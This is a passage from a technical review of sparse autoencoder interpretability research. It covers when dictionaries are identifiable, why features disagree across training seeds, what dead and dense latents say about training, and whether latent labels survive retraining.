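Mathematicians have worked out when sparse data determine a dictionary uniquely. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015) that relies on the spark condition. A dictionary $A$ satisfies this condition at sparsity $k$ if, for any coefficient vectors $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries each,

$$Af = Af' \quad\text{implies}\quad f = f'.$$

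Equivalently, any $2k$ of the dictionary's directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A dictionary with directions for "blue", for "square" and for their sum fails at $k = 2$, because the third latent alone produces the same activation as the first two together.

The theorem concerns two dictionaries that both satisfy the spark condition. It guarantees that a certain set of

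$$n = k\binom{M}{k}^2$$

sparse coefficient vectors exists, where $M$ is the width. If both dictionaries exactly reproduce the activations built from this set, using at most $k$ latents each time, they must be identical apart from the order, scale and sign of their directions.

Real dictionaries fall far short of these requirements. For 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, the formula gives about $10^{133}$ examples, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. For their small synthetic test, with 16 directions and $k = 3$, it gives about 940,000 examples, and they used 50,000. The dictionaries in that test still recovered the true directions well, so the formula's number is sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check whether real data contain the required set, and they treat agreement on language models as empirical evidence only.

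Dictionaries also can't reconstruct activations exactly. With 64 active latents, Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries left about 11% of the variance unexplained, so different dictionaries can make different errors. The theorem also assumes that at most $k$ directions produce each activation, but one token may involve many more features than another.

Song and colleagues suggest checking the spark condition by testing whether the encoder returns exactly the coefficients given to the decoder. They prove that an SAE satisfies the condition if it passes this test for every $k$-sparse vector. But an ordinary encoder can't pass if $k$ is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. To return the right coefficients for every pair of active latents, each encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with all others. $W_{enc}W_{dec}$ would then be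 the $M \times M$ identity matrix, which is impossible with fewer than $M$ dimensions. The spark condition may still hold in such a dictionary, but this test can't establish it.

The theorem also can't explain why recovery peaked at $k = 8$ in the synthetic test, because the spark condition would require 16 independent directions and the data had only eight dimensions.

Even when the spark condition holds, it says nothing about near-ties. Two directions with a cosine of 0.99 are linearly independent, yet replacing one with the other at a coefficient of 1 changes the activation by a squared length of only 0.02. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore uses a stricter condition, the restricted isometry property:

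$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert W_{dec}\,z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

A small $\delta$ means that any change in the coefficients causes a change of similar size in the activation. For the two nearly parallel directions, $\delta$ is 0.99.

The paper requires this only for combinations of latents that pairs of real inputs activate. If reconstruction error is also low and latents appear in varied enough combinations, two runs must have nearly the same directions and coefficients. The combinations would not be varied enough if two latents always appeared together, for example, because the data would contain no examples of either one alone.

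A second theorem in the paper shows that some dictionaries allow several equally accurate encoders, which activate different latents for the same input. Two runs could therefore learn the same directions and still identify different features in the same sentence. In a synthetic test with SAEs that allow negative coefficients, matched directions had a mean cosine of 0.935, but the overlap between the sets of active latents was only 0.49. Applying a slower solver to the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.91, so the encoder caused most of the disagreement. For ordinary TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M, the solver lowered the overlap from 0.40 to 0.35, so a weak encoder doesn't fully explain the disagreement there.

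### Too many latents, too few, and frequent concepts

The theorem also assumes that the dictionaries are the right size, and nobody knows the right size for a language model. Song and colleagues tested mismatched sizes on synthetic data, where they could compare each learned dictionary with the true directions as well as with dictionaries from other runs.

| Latents | True directions | Mean cosine with true directions | PW-MCC between runs |
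|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as true directions, the dictionaries found nearly all the true directions but agreed less with each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, meaning that several latents match the same true direction well and different runs settle on different ones. Part of the gap between recovery and agreement also comes from how the scores are computed, since the comparison with the true directions covers only the best 80 latents, while PW-MCC covers all 160.

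When the dictionaries had only a tenth of the latents they needed, recovery and agreement both fell. Even these lower scores overstate the match. A repeat in 20 dimensions gave similar values, 0.74 and 0.62, but a random direction in that space would have a best match of about 0.67 among 800 others.

Dividing the 800 true directions into groups that occur together raised PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs, from 0.62 with one group to 0.67 with 100. Recovery of the true directions stayed at about 0.74. Agreement can therefore rise without better recovery, which limits the use of PW-MCC as a proxy for recovery.

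In language, a few concepts are very common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided the 800 directions into ten groups of 80 and made the group of rank $i$ appear with probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$. The number of latents that went to each group was roughly

$$D_i \approx M\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34.$$

An exponent above 1 means common groups get more than their proportional share of latents. The most common group appears ten times as often as the rarest but gets 22 times as many latents. With 80 latents in total, the most common group gets about 36 and the rarest gets fewer than two, although each group contains 80 directions.

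More tokens wouldn't change this, because the proportions would stay the same. Only a wider dictionary would give the rare group more latents. In a larger simulation with 400,000 true directions, common latents were only slightly more reproducible than rare ones in dictionaries of 80 or 160 latents. The link between frequency and reproducibility became clear at 1,000 latents and strong at 10,000. Rare latents in real dictionaries may therefore agree poorly because of limited width as well as too few examples.

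### Different directions in the same space

Suppose three features of a model lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space. One run learns the axes. Another learns

$$u_1 = \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right),\quad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right),\quad u_3 = \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right).$$

These directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. But their highest cosine with any axis is 0.67, so no latent in one run has a cosine above 0.7 with any latent in the other.

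Whether the loss favours the axes depends on how the features occur together. The table compares the two dictionaries when coefficients can't be negative.

| Activation | Active latents, axes | Sum of coefficients, axes | Active latents, second run | Sum of coefficients, second run | Squared error, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
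| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.11 |

When all three features are active at equal strength, the dictionaries tie. When two are active, the dictionaries also tie under an L1 penalty because their coefficients have the same sum, but a limit on the number of active latents favours the axes. When only one is active, both kinds of sparsity favour the axes. But if that happens on only one token in 10,000, the average advantage is tiny, and small training errors can outweigh it. Sparsity therefore picks out one set of directions when features often appear alone or in small, varied groups.

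Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills. In sets of equal size, unstable latents filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, while stable latents filled about 80%. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also captured another run's unstable latents almost as well as the other run's own main directions did.

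However, a region with 450 to 500 dimensions is large enough to overlap substantially by chance. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the other run's variance on average. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It did almost as well on another run as on its own, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.67, whereas marking every latent as unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable latents therefore occupy a similar region in every run. This is consistent with runs learning different directions within a shared space, but rare and poorly learned latents might also gather in one region.

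To test whether a shared space could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional activations, each combining eight of 100 known directions. Eighty directions were spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 spread-out directions reappeared in nearly every run. Those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the space they spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

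This setup breaks the spark condition, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. But rotation within the plane can't fully explain the result. With four directions spaced 90 degrees apart, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which is close enough to pass the 0.7 cutoff. If each run had spread its latents around the plane, almost all of them would have matched. The latents must instead have bunched together or tilted out of the plane by mixing in other features.

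The true directions were still partly recoverable. For examples with one active unstable latent, Gerasimov and colleagues subtracted the contributions of all the other latents and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the original latents were. But putting these centres into the dictionary and retraining the encoder didn't improve explained variance, so the loss did little to push the SAE toward them. The method also requires knowing that there are 20 directions.

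Gerasimov and colleagues say their results support one mechanism for instability but do not show that it produces every unstable latent in a real model. The sizes of their stable and unstable groups also depend on the chosen thresholds. About 8% of latents remained unstable after 10 billion tokens, which could result from either persistent ties or a persistent optimisation problem.

### Concepts that are not single directions

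A model may represent some concepts along a curve or surface (a manifold). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a group of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. An SAE has to cover such a shape with straight directions, and there may be many ways to do it.

If activations are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE uses one latent at a time, three latents 120 degrees apart reconstruct the activations just as well after a 60-degree rotation, but each then has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest counterpart. The disagreement is easier to miss with eight evenly spaced latents. Rotating them by 22.5 degrees leaves every latent with a match at a cosine of 0.92, so all of them count as reappearing, but only a third of the inputs that activate either latent in a matched pair activate both.

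In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla and colleagues argue that concepts with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of latents, so, as Gerasimov and colleagues summarise the argument, differences between seeds are to be expected. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* gives a more optimistic account, in which latents are patches that together cover a manifold. In its theory, the patches are identifiable if reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the manifold densely, concepts that occur together are distinct, and they occur in varied combinations. The last condition can fail for a circle. Two latents that allow negative coefficients can reconstruct the circle exactly, but both are active at almost every point, so other pairs of directions fit the data equally well.

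### Splitting, composition and absorption

Dictionaries can also divide the same information into units of different sizes. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues describe a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that split into latents for letters, digits and encoded characters.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs find canonical units, defined as a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Its first method, stitching, adds latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one. If a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already covers that information, and the latent has to replace its counterparts there instead of being added alongside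 them.

Leask and colleagues applied stitching to GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents and to two Gemma Scope dictionaries. The wide dictionaries contained both kinds of latent, so the narrow ones were incomplete. They sorted the latents using a cosine cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, which is another reason not to treat 0.7 as a universal boundary.

Some wide-dictionary latents were close to several narrow-dictionary ones at once and seemed to combine them, which sparsity encourages. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, a combined latent also lowers the sum of coefficients from 2 to 1.41.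 A penalty on either the number of active latents or the sum of their coefficients would therefore favour a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, even though the model has only the six separate features.

The same example shows how two dictionaries of equal width can disagree. With seven latents, a dictionary could contain the six basic features and one combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, the loss is the same whichever one the dictionary contains, and more data would not change that. Two runs would therefore learn the same combination only a ninth of the time.

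Leask and colleagues looked for combined latents directly by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This alone doesn't prove that the model builds "Einstein" from those parts, because an SAE will produce some decomposition of almost any set of directions. But the parts resembled latents that narrower dictionaries had learned independently, which makes the result more convincing.

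Chanin and colleagues studied absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose one latent responds to words that begin with S and another to the word "short". Since "short" begins with S, the specific latent can include the general direction, and the general latent can stay inactive on that word. This uses one fewer active latent without increasing the error. The general latent then has exceptions that its label doesn't cover, which may differ between runs if they depend on which specific latents form. Because absorption can lower the loss, there is little reason to expect more training to remove it, and more training didn't reliably remove it in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments.

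### Is there a true list of features?

Researchers disagree about whether these problems hide a true list of features or show that there isn't one. Song and colleagues think the field should keep aiming for highly consistent features. They point out that some SAEs already reach a PW-MCC of about 0.8, and that circuits built from a vocabulary that changes between runs are hard to validate. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes the stronger argument that if a model has one true mechanism, two SAEs that imply different ones can't both be right.

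Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful decomposition of the activations, but don't claim that they are the features the model itself uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary width that works best for the task. Song and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who found that incompatible mechanistic explanations can fit the same model behaviour.

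Whether two different dictionaries can both be right depends on what an analyst claims from them. In the three-dimensional example, both dictionaries correctly describe the space and reconstruct (1, 1, 1) exactly. They conflict only if the analyst claims that each one lists the model's separate units. If the features sometimes occur alone, the data may still support one list over the other, so a tie on most activations doesn't prove that there is no true list.

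Agreement between runs can't show which dictionary is right either. The coloured-shape example has six true features by construction, but every run of a nine-latent dictionary might learn the same nine combinations of colour and shape, so the runs would agree perfectly on the wrong features. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because a seven-latent dictionary could vary between runs even though the six true features stay the same.

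The case for a true list is therefore strongest for latents that reappear across seeds and widths and that the model demonstrably uses as separate units. For the others, a claim about the space that several latents span may hold up better than a claim about any one of them. An analyst can often make this weaker claim, such as that a group of directions carries information about weekdays, without deciding whether a true list exists.

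## What do dead and dense latents reveal about training?

Comparing seeds takes at least two training runs, but an analyst with only one run can still count how often each latent activates. Researchers pay most attention to dead latents, which never activate over some stretch of text, and dense latents, which activate on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%. They often treat both as signs of a badly trained dictionary.

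### When a latent counts as dead

Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. If tokens are independent, a latent that activates on one token in 50 million has an 82% chance of never activating in that window, so it would usually be called dead. The chance of never activating falls to 0.7% over 250 million tokens and rises to 97% over 1.31 million, the sample size Lim and colleagues used to evaluate their dictionaries.

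A fixed window also makes more latents look dead in wide dictionaries, even if all of them work, because at the same k each latent activates less often on average. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, many "dead" latents still activated, but too rarely to be detected in the window. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had settled in poor local minima. On real text, the count of dead latents could include latents for rare features. A latent for a behaviour that occurs on one token in 10 million would look dead in 37% of 10-million-token windows.

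### Why latents die

A latent that is never active adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss provides no gradient for updating its weights. A latent can stay inactive because its score is negative on every input or, in a TopK dictionary, because its score is positive but never among the k largest.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that many latents are dead before training starts. With biases at zero, the score of a latent with encoder row $w$ is

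$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts at −10 and never activates, while one with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and is positive on every input. The team measures the imbalance by $\gamma$, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive the share of latents whose score is never positive as

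$$\Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 activations. The formula gives about 2% for $\gamma = 2$ and 30% for $\gamma = 8$, and approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. Competition for the top k places kills many more. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ ranked the starting death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for negative scores and 0.89 for TopK.

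Training revives the two kinds of dead latent at very different speeds. In synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that had been outranked for the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the active latents shrank. Those with negative scores recovered only as the SAE's bias learned the mean, and some were still dead after 2 million steps (about 8 billion tokens). With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead at that point. Subtracting the mean before training prevented most dead latents. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, a dictionary of 2,048 latents trained this way captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary four times as wide.

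The problem of dead latents was worst in protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, so if a language-model dictionary has a high share of them, the cause is probably something other than the model itself. High learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also kill latents during training.

### How the remedies work

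Resampling replaces dead latents outright. The version in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) has five steps:

1. List the latents that have not activated since the last check.
2. Draw one random activation for each of them.
3. Compute what the current dictionary fails to reconstruct in each activation, and scale this error to length 1.
4. Make that error the latent's new decoder direction, and a tenth of it the new encoder row.
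5. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.

Tied initialization sets each encoder row parallel to its own decoder direction before training begins. A likely reason it helps is that each latent then activates on inputs that its decoder direction can partly reconstruct, so it is useful from the first step.

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, called AuxK, works throughout training. It takes the main reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and lets the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. Training then minimizes

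$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Dead latents receive a training signal again, at about 10% more computing cost. Without either remedy, up to 90% of latents died in a GPT-2 dictionary with 2 million latents. With one or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell as training continued.

AuxK gives no training signal to a latent with a negative score, because that latent contributes nothing to $\hat{e}$. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mostly prevents more latents from dying and does little for those that start with negative scores.

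The auxiliary loss can also hide differences between training methods. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares standard encoders with ones that score latents by cosine similarity. On Gemma 2 2B, after training on 50 million tokens without the auxiliary loss, the standard encoder left 54% to 69% of latents dead and the cosine version at most 0.1%. In the paper's main runs, which used the auxiliary loss, at least 99% of latents were alive under both methods and reconstruction was nearly equal. The cosine version still scored 14.6% higher on sparse probing, so two dictionaries with few dead latents can differ in the quality of their live ones.

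### Dead shares in the largest dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million were alive. Their own dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 used tied initialization and AuxK, and 7% of its latents were dead, although they lacked the compute to train it to convergence. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports both very high and very low shares of dead latents for dictionaries of 1 million latents. All of these counts treat a latent as dead if it does not activate over 10 million tokens.

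| Dictionary | Activations | Width | Dead share | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | about 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, residual stream | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |
| Wang and colleagues, before their changes | Llama-3.1-8B, attention output | 1 million | 87% | about 130,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, after their changes | Llama-3.1-8B, attention output | 1 million | below 1% | about 1 million |

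The GPT-4 dictionary is less than half as wide as Anthropic's but has more live latents, so width alone is a poor guide to how many usable directions a dictionary contains.

Wang and colleagues link dead latents to low effective rank in the activations. Attention outputs, which attention layers add to the residual stream, have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Keeping 39% of the dimensions of an attention output was enough to recover 99% of the language model's performance, while the other two sites needed over 95%. In a public suite of Llama dictionaries, sites with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

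A random starting direction points partly into dimensions where these activations hardly vary. To fix this, the team projects every starting direction onto the dimensions with the most variance and copies the result into the encoder. At 1 million latents, this still left many dead, and getting the dead share below 1% also required an optimizer that updates only the latents with a training signal. At the largest widths, this initialization left more dead latents than AuxK did but gave a lower reconstruction error, so the latents that AuxK revived contributed little.

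This remedy's success doesn't prove that low rank causes the deaths, and Wang and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Simon and colleagues propose a mechanism for extreme cases. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 dimensions hold 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those four can reach the top k. Subtracting the mean still left 73% of latents dead at the start of training and about 58% dead at the end. Rescaling the dimensions to equal variance removed these deaths.

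The effect of k is less consistent. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies dictionaries for text-retrieval models, the share of dead latents for one model fell from 29% at k = 64 to 4% at k = 256. Adding an auxiliary loss at k = 64 cut it to 0.4%. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) also found that dictionaries with low k needed much longer training to revive their dead latents, and some never fully revived them.

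Lim and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-70M, where 69.3% of latents never activated at k = 256, despite tied initialization and AuxK, compared with 0.17% at k = 64 and 1.4% at k = 128. About another 9% at k = 256 activated fewer than 100 times in the test sample. The remaining 1,750 or so latents, 21% of the dictionary, account for nearly all activations. If 256 latents are active on every token, each of these activates on almost 15% of tokens on average, which is dense by the usual definition. The average at k = 64 is 0.8%.

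Gao and colleagues had seen a similar change in GPT-2 small, where dictionaries began to fill with dense latents at k = 256. The effect was strong at k = 512, close to the model's 768 dimensions. With so many active latents, they argue, a dictionary can do well by simply learning the directions of greatest variance. The same thing may have happened in Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, since their k of 256 is half of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. If so, the dead and dense latents have the same cause, and training on more tokens would not remove it.

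### How dead latents distort agreement scores

Dead latents can raise or lower the agreement score between runs even when the live latents agree equally well. Suppose 70% of latents are dead and never move from their starting directions, while the live ones match across runs with a mean cosine of 0.80. If the runs start from different weights, the dead latents match only at the chance level, about 0.18 in 512 dimensions, and the overall mean is 0.37. If the runs share their starting weights, the dead latents match perfectly and the overall mean is 0.94.

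Restricting the score to live latents fixes this, but dictionaries like those of Lim and colleagues at k = 256 would still score low, because few of their live latents were stable either.

Duplicate latents can also make agreement look better than it is. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports dead latents, duplicate latents and agreement for a method that searches for the best coefficients for each activation instead of using an encoder. One stripped-down version on Pythia-160M had 9,767 dead latents out of 12,288 and a mean matched cosine of 0.29. Of the 2,521 live latents, 2,144 were duplicates, so only 377 were both live and distinct. If the dead ones matched at chance, the live ones must have averaged about 0.8, which would look like good agreement without the duplicate count.

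Adding a step that corrects coefficient size removed all the dead latents and raised agreement to 0.84, but left 3,191 duplicates. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, agreement fell. The full method, which penalizes similar latents that activate together, had slightly lower agreement, at 0.81, but no dead or duplicate latents. Ranking these versions by agreement alone would put the more redundant dictionary first.

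Resampling can also temporarily inflate agreement, as in the early peak Liu observed, so a score taken soon after resampling is unreliable.

### Are dense latents a training failure?

Sparsity is supposed to give each latent a narrow meaning, so a latent that activates on a third of all tokens looks like a mistake. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in dictionaries trained in different ways on GPT-2 small. They often found pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions, in which the less dense latent seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that these pairs result from "optimization failure", with one latent cancelling activity that the other should not have had.

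In the same examination, the two densest latents in every dictionary were the same pair of features, one stronger later in the context and the other stronger earlier. The third densest always marked the first token. This consistency is a reason to take dense latents seriously, since a random training failure would be unlikely to produce the same features every time.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense latents track signals that are themselves dense in the model. In their main experiment, they trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B with 1 billion tokens, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on what remained. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. Dictionaries trained without the dense subspace learned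 almost no dense latents, while the control dictionaries still learned many. This held for dictionary widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

The experiment shows that dense latents depend on a particular subspace of the model's activations, and that an SAE doesn't produce them from just any data. But removing that subspace would also eliminate the dense latents if it contained many sparse features that SAEs tend to merge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the subspace densely. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be mixtures of sparse features.

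They also measured how often dense latents form opposite pairs. For each latent $i$, they computed

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e$ is the encoder row and $d$ the decoder direction. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the team found none. Their interpretation is that the pair represents one line. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs one latent for each end of a signal that takes both positive and negative values.

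If one latent in each pair cancels the other's errors, both must be active on the same token. If the two cover opposite ends of a line, they should activate on different tokens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same question, reports that paired latents never activate together, which favours the second explanation, at least for the dictionaries in that study.

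The workshop paper also reports that the dense subspace stays much the same across seeds, but the individual dense latents change. This fits the earlier account of different directions in a shared space. Sun and colleagues note that dense latents are active together so often that a rotated set would reconstruct the activations equally well. The change in individual latents is harder to reconcile with Song and colleagues' finding that the most frequent latents agreed best across runs. But their top group starts at 2.7% of tokens, so it may contain few latents above the 10% threshold.

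### What the dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope dictionaries into six classes with automated tests.

| Class | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | tracks the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | sentence and paragraph types mostly before layer 10 |
| Context-binding | steering along it moves the output toward a topic of the current text | middle layers |
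| Nullspace | over 20% of the encoder row lies in ten directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first character | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Meaningful-word | the token being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts activation | early layers |
| Principal component | cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | one pair per layer |

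The evidence that dense latents serve a function varies by class and is strongest for one nullspace latent. Removing it changed how uncertain the model was about the next token, and freezing the model's normalization step shrank that change, which suggests that the model uses this direction to regulate its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so membership in the class isn't enough to establish a latent's function. Only 21 of the 114 latents that passed the alphabet test at layer 25 were dense, so that test isn't specific to dense latents.

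Context-binding latents appear to stand for different things in different texts. For the eleven pairs that steered best, a language model judging the output rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. This is consistent with a direction that marks whichever topic is current, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general property too abstract for the judge to recognise.

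Across all layers, the classes account for less than half of the dense latents. The rest could have functions nobody has identified, or they could be mixtures of sparse features or rotated versions of known signals.

### Does longer training remove them?

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues plot the number of dense latents during training for each dictionary in their removal experiment. All the curves level off within about 100,000 steps and stay flat. Dense latents are therefore unlikely to be a temporary stage that a somewhat longer run would correct, though the runs ended at 1 billion tokens. A lasting training failure is still possible, because it would also produce a flat curve. A constant number also doesn't mean that the same latents stay dense.

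Two later results suggest that some dense latents depend on how researchers set up the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on toy data in which 11 features were active on average. When k, the number of active latents, was 11, the SAEs learned the true features exactly. When k was five, they mixed features that tend to occur together, and the latents for frequent features were distorted most. A dense latent can therefore follow a real signal but have the wrong direction because k is too small.

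Simon and colleagues found that a large mean makes some latents active on every input. Sun and colleagues observed a group of very frequent latents aligned with the decoder bias, which comes to approximate the mean in many SAEs. Some of the unexplained dense latents may therefore reconstruct a constant offset. Nobody has tested this on Gemma by subtracting the mean and counting the dense latents again.

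Whether to train dense latents away is also still disputed. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Google DeepMind researchers proposed changing the sparsity penalty to discourage them. A commenter objected that if the latents are axes of a dense subspace, splitting them into latents that fire less often could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The removal experiment supports that concern for the subspace as a whole, but it can't show which individual latents are worth keeping.

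### Can either count tell when training is finished?

A dead count that is still falling between checkpoints is good evidence that a run is unfinished, but a low dead count is not good evidence that it is finished. At k = 64, Lim and colleagues' dictionaries ended with almost no dead latents, yet about a third of their latents failed to reappear in both other runs. A high share of dead latents that has stopped falling suggests a problem with k, the learning rate or the shape of the activations, and an analyst should check these before training on more tokens.

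The dense count is even less useful as a stopping rule, because it settles early. Sun and colleagues' curves were flat after about 100,000 steps, while the share of stable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries was still rising after more than a million. A large number of dense latents can be a sign that k is too close to the number of dimensions. To check whether the dense part of a dictionary has converged, an analyst has to compare the subspaces from two runs, because individual latents may differ even when the subspace is the same.

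## Do feature labels survive retraining?

Most analysts read a latent's label and never look at its direction, so the amount of work that retraining a dictionary creates for them depends on whether the labels carry over. *Position* (2025), an earlier version of Song and colleagues' paper, points out that if latents change between runs, researchers have to label each new dictionary from scratch. If they can match the latents, they can reuse the old labels. The paper also mentions dictionaries trained on private data, where outsiders see only the directions and labels. Outsiders have more reason to trust those labels if a second run would produce them too.

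### Do matched latents get the same label?

Song and colleagues compared labels across two TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M that differed only in seed. They matched the latents one to one and sorted the pairs into five bands by decoder cosine. GPT-4.1 labeled each latent using the ten passages, out of 100,000 texts, that activated it most strongly. It then rated how similar each pair's labels were, from 1 to 10. Each band's rating is the average over 20 sampled pairs.

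| Decoder cosine | Pairs in band | Label similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 to 0.113 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.113 to 0.195 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.195 to 0.336 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.336 to 0.580 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.580 to 1.000 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Weighting each band by its size gives an average of about 7.5 for the whole dictionary, so most labels would carry over in some form. But the top band holds 83% of the pairs and includes cosines on both sides of the usual 0.7 cutoff. An average over 20 of its pairs doesn't show whether two latents with a cosine of 0.7 tend to get the same label, or whether their cosine has to be 0.9.

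In the published examples, cosine and label similarity are only loosely related below the top band. One pair of latents with a cosine between 0.336 and 0.580, below the 0.7 cutoff, got labels about the word "yellow" in both runs, with a label similarity of 9. Another pair in the same band got "diseases, particularly cancer" in one run and scientific terms for important issues in the other, with a label similarity of 5. Ten top passages give a coarse picture of a latent, so two latents can share a label but differ on weaker activations.

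In a smaller comparison across training budgets, Ghosh and colleagues matched latents from a ReLU dictionary trained on 5 million activations of Gemma 2 2B with latents from the reference dictionary, trained on 500 million. They published one pair from each of three ranges of alignment.

| Mean encoder and decoder cosine | Label at 5 million | Label at 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | the word "average" and nearby mathematical or statistical expressions | mathematical formatting, LaTeX and variable subscripts |
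| 0.4 to 0.6 | medical topics, especially cancer and research | mathematical expressions, code and sequential lists |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | comparative adjectives and adverbs | comparative adjectives and adverbs |

The encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner in all three pairs, so their agreement alone doesn't guarantee a similar label. The examples can't show how labels change with alignment, because there are only three and the team selected them. The labels in the least aligned pair, which both concern mathematics, have more in common than those in the middle pair.

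### How much do labels vary within a single dictionary?

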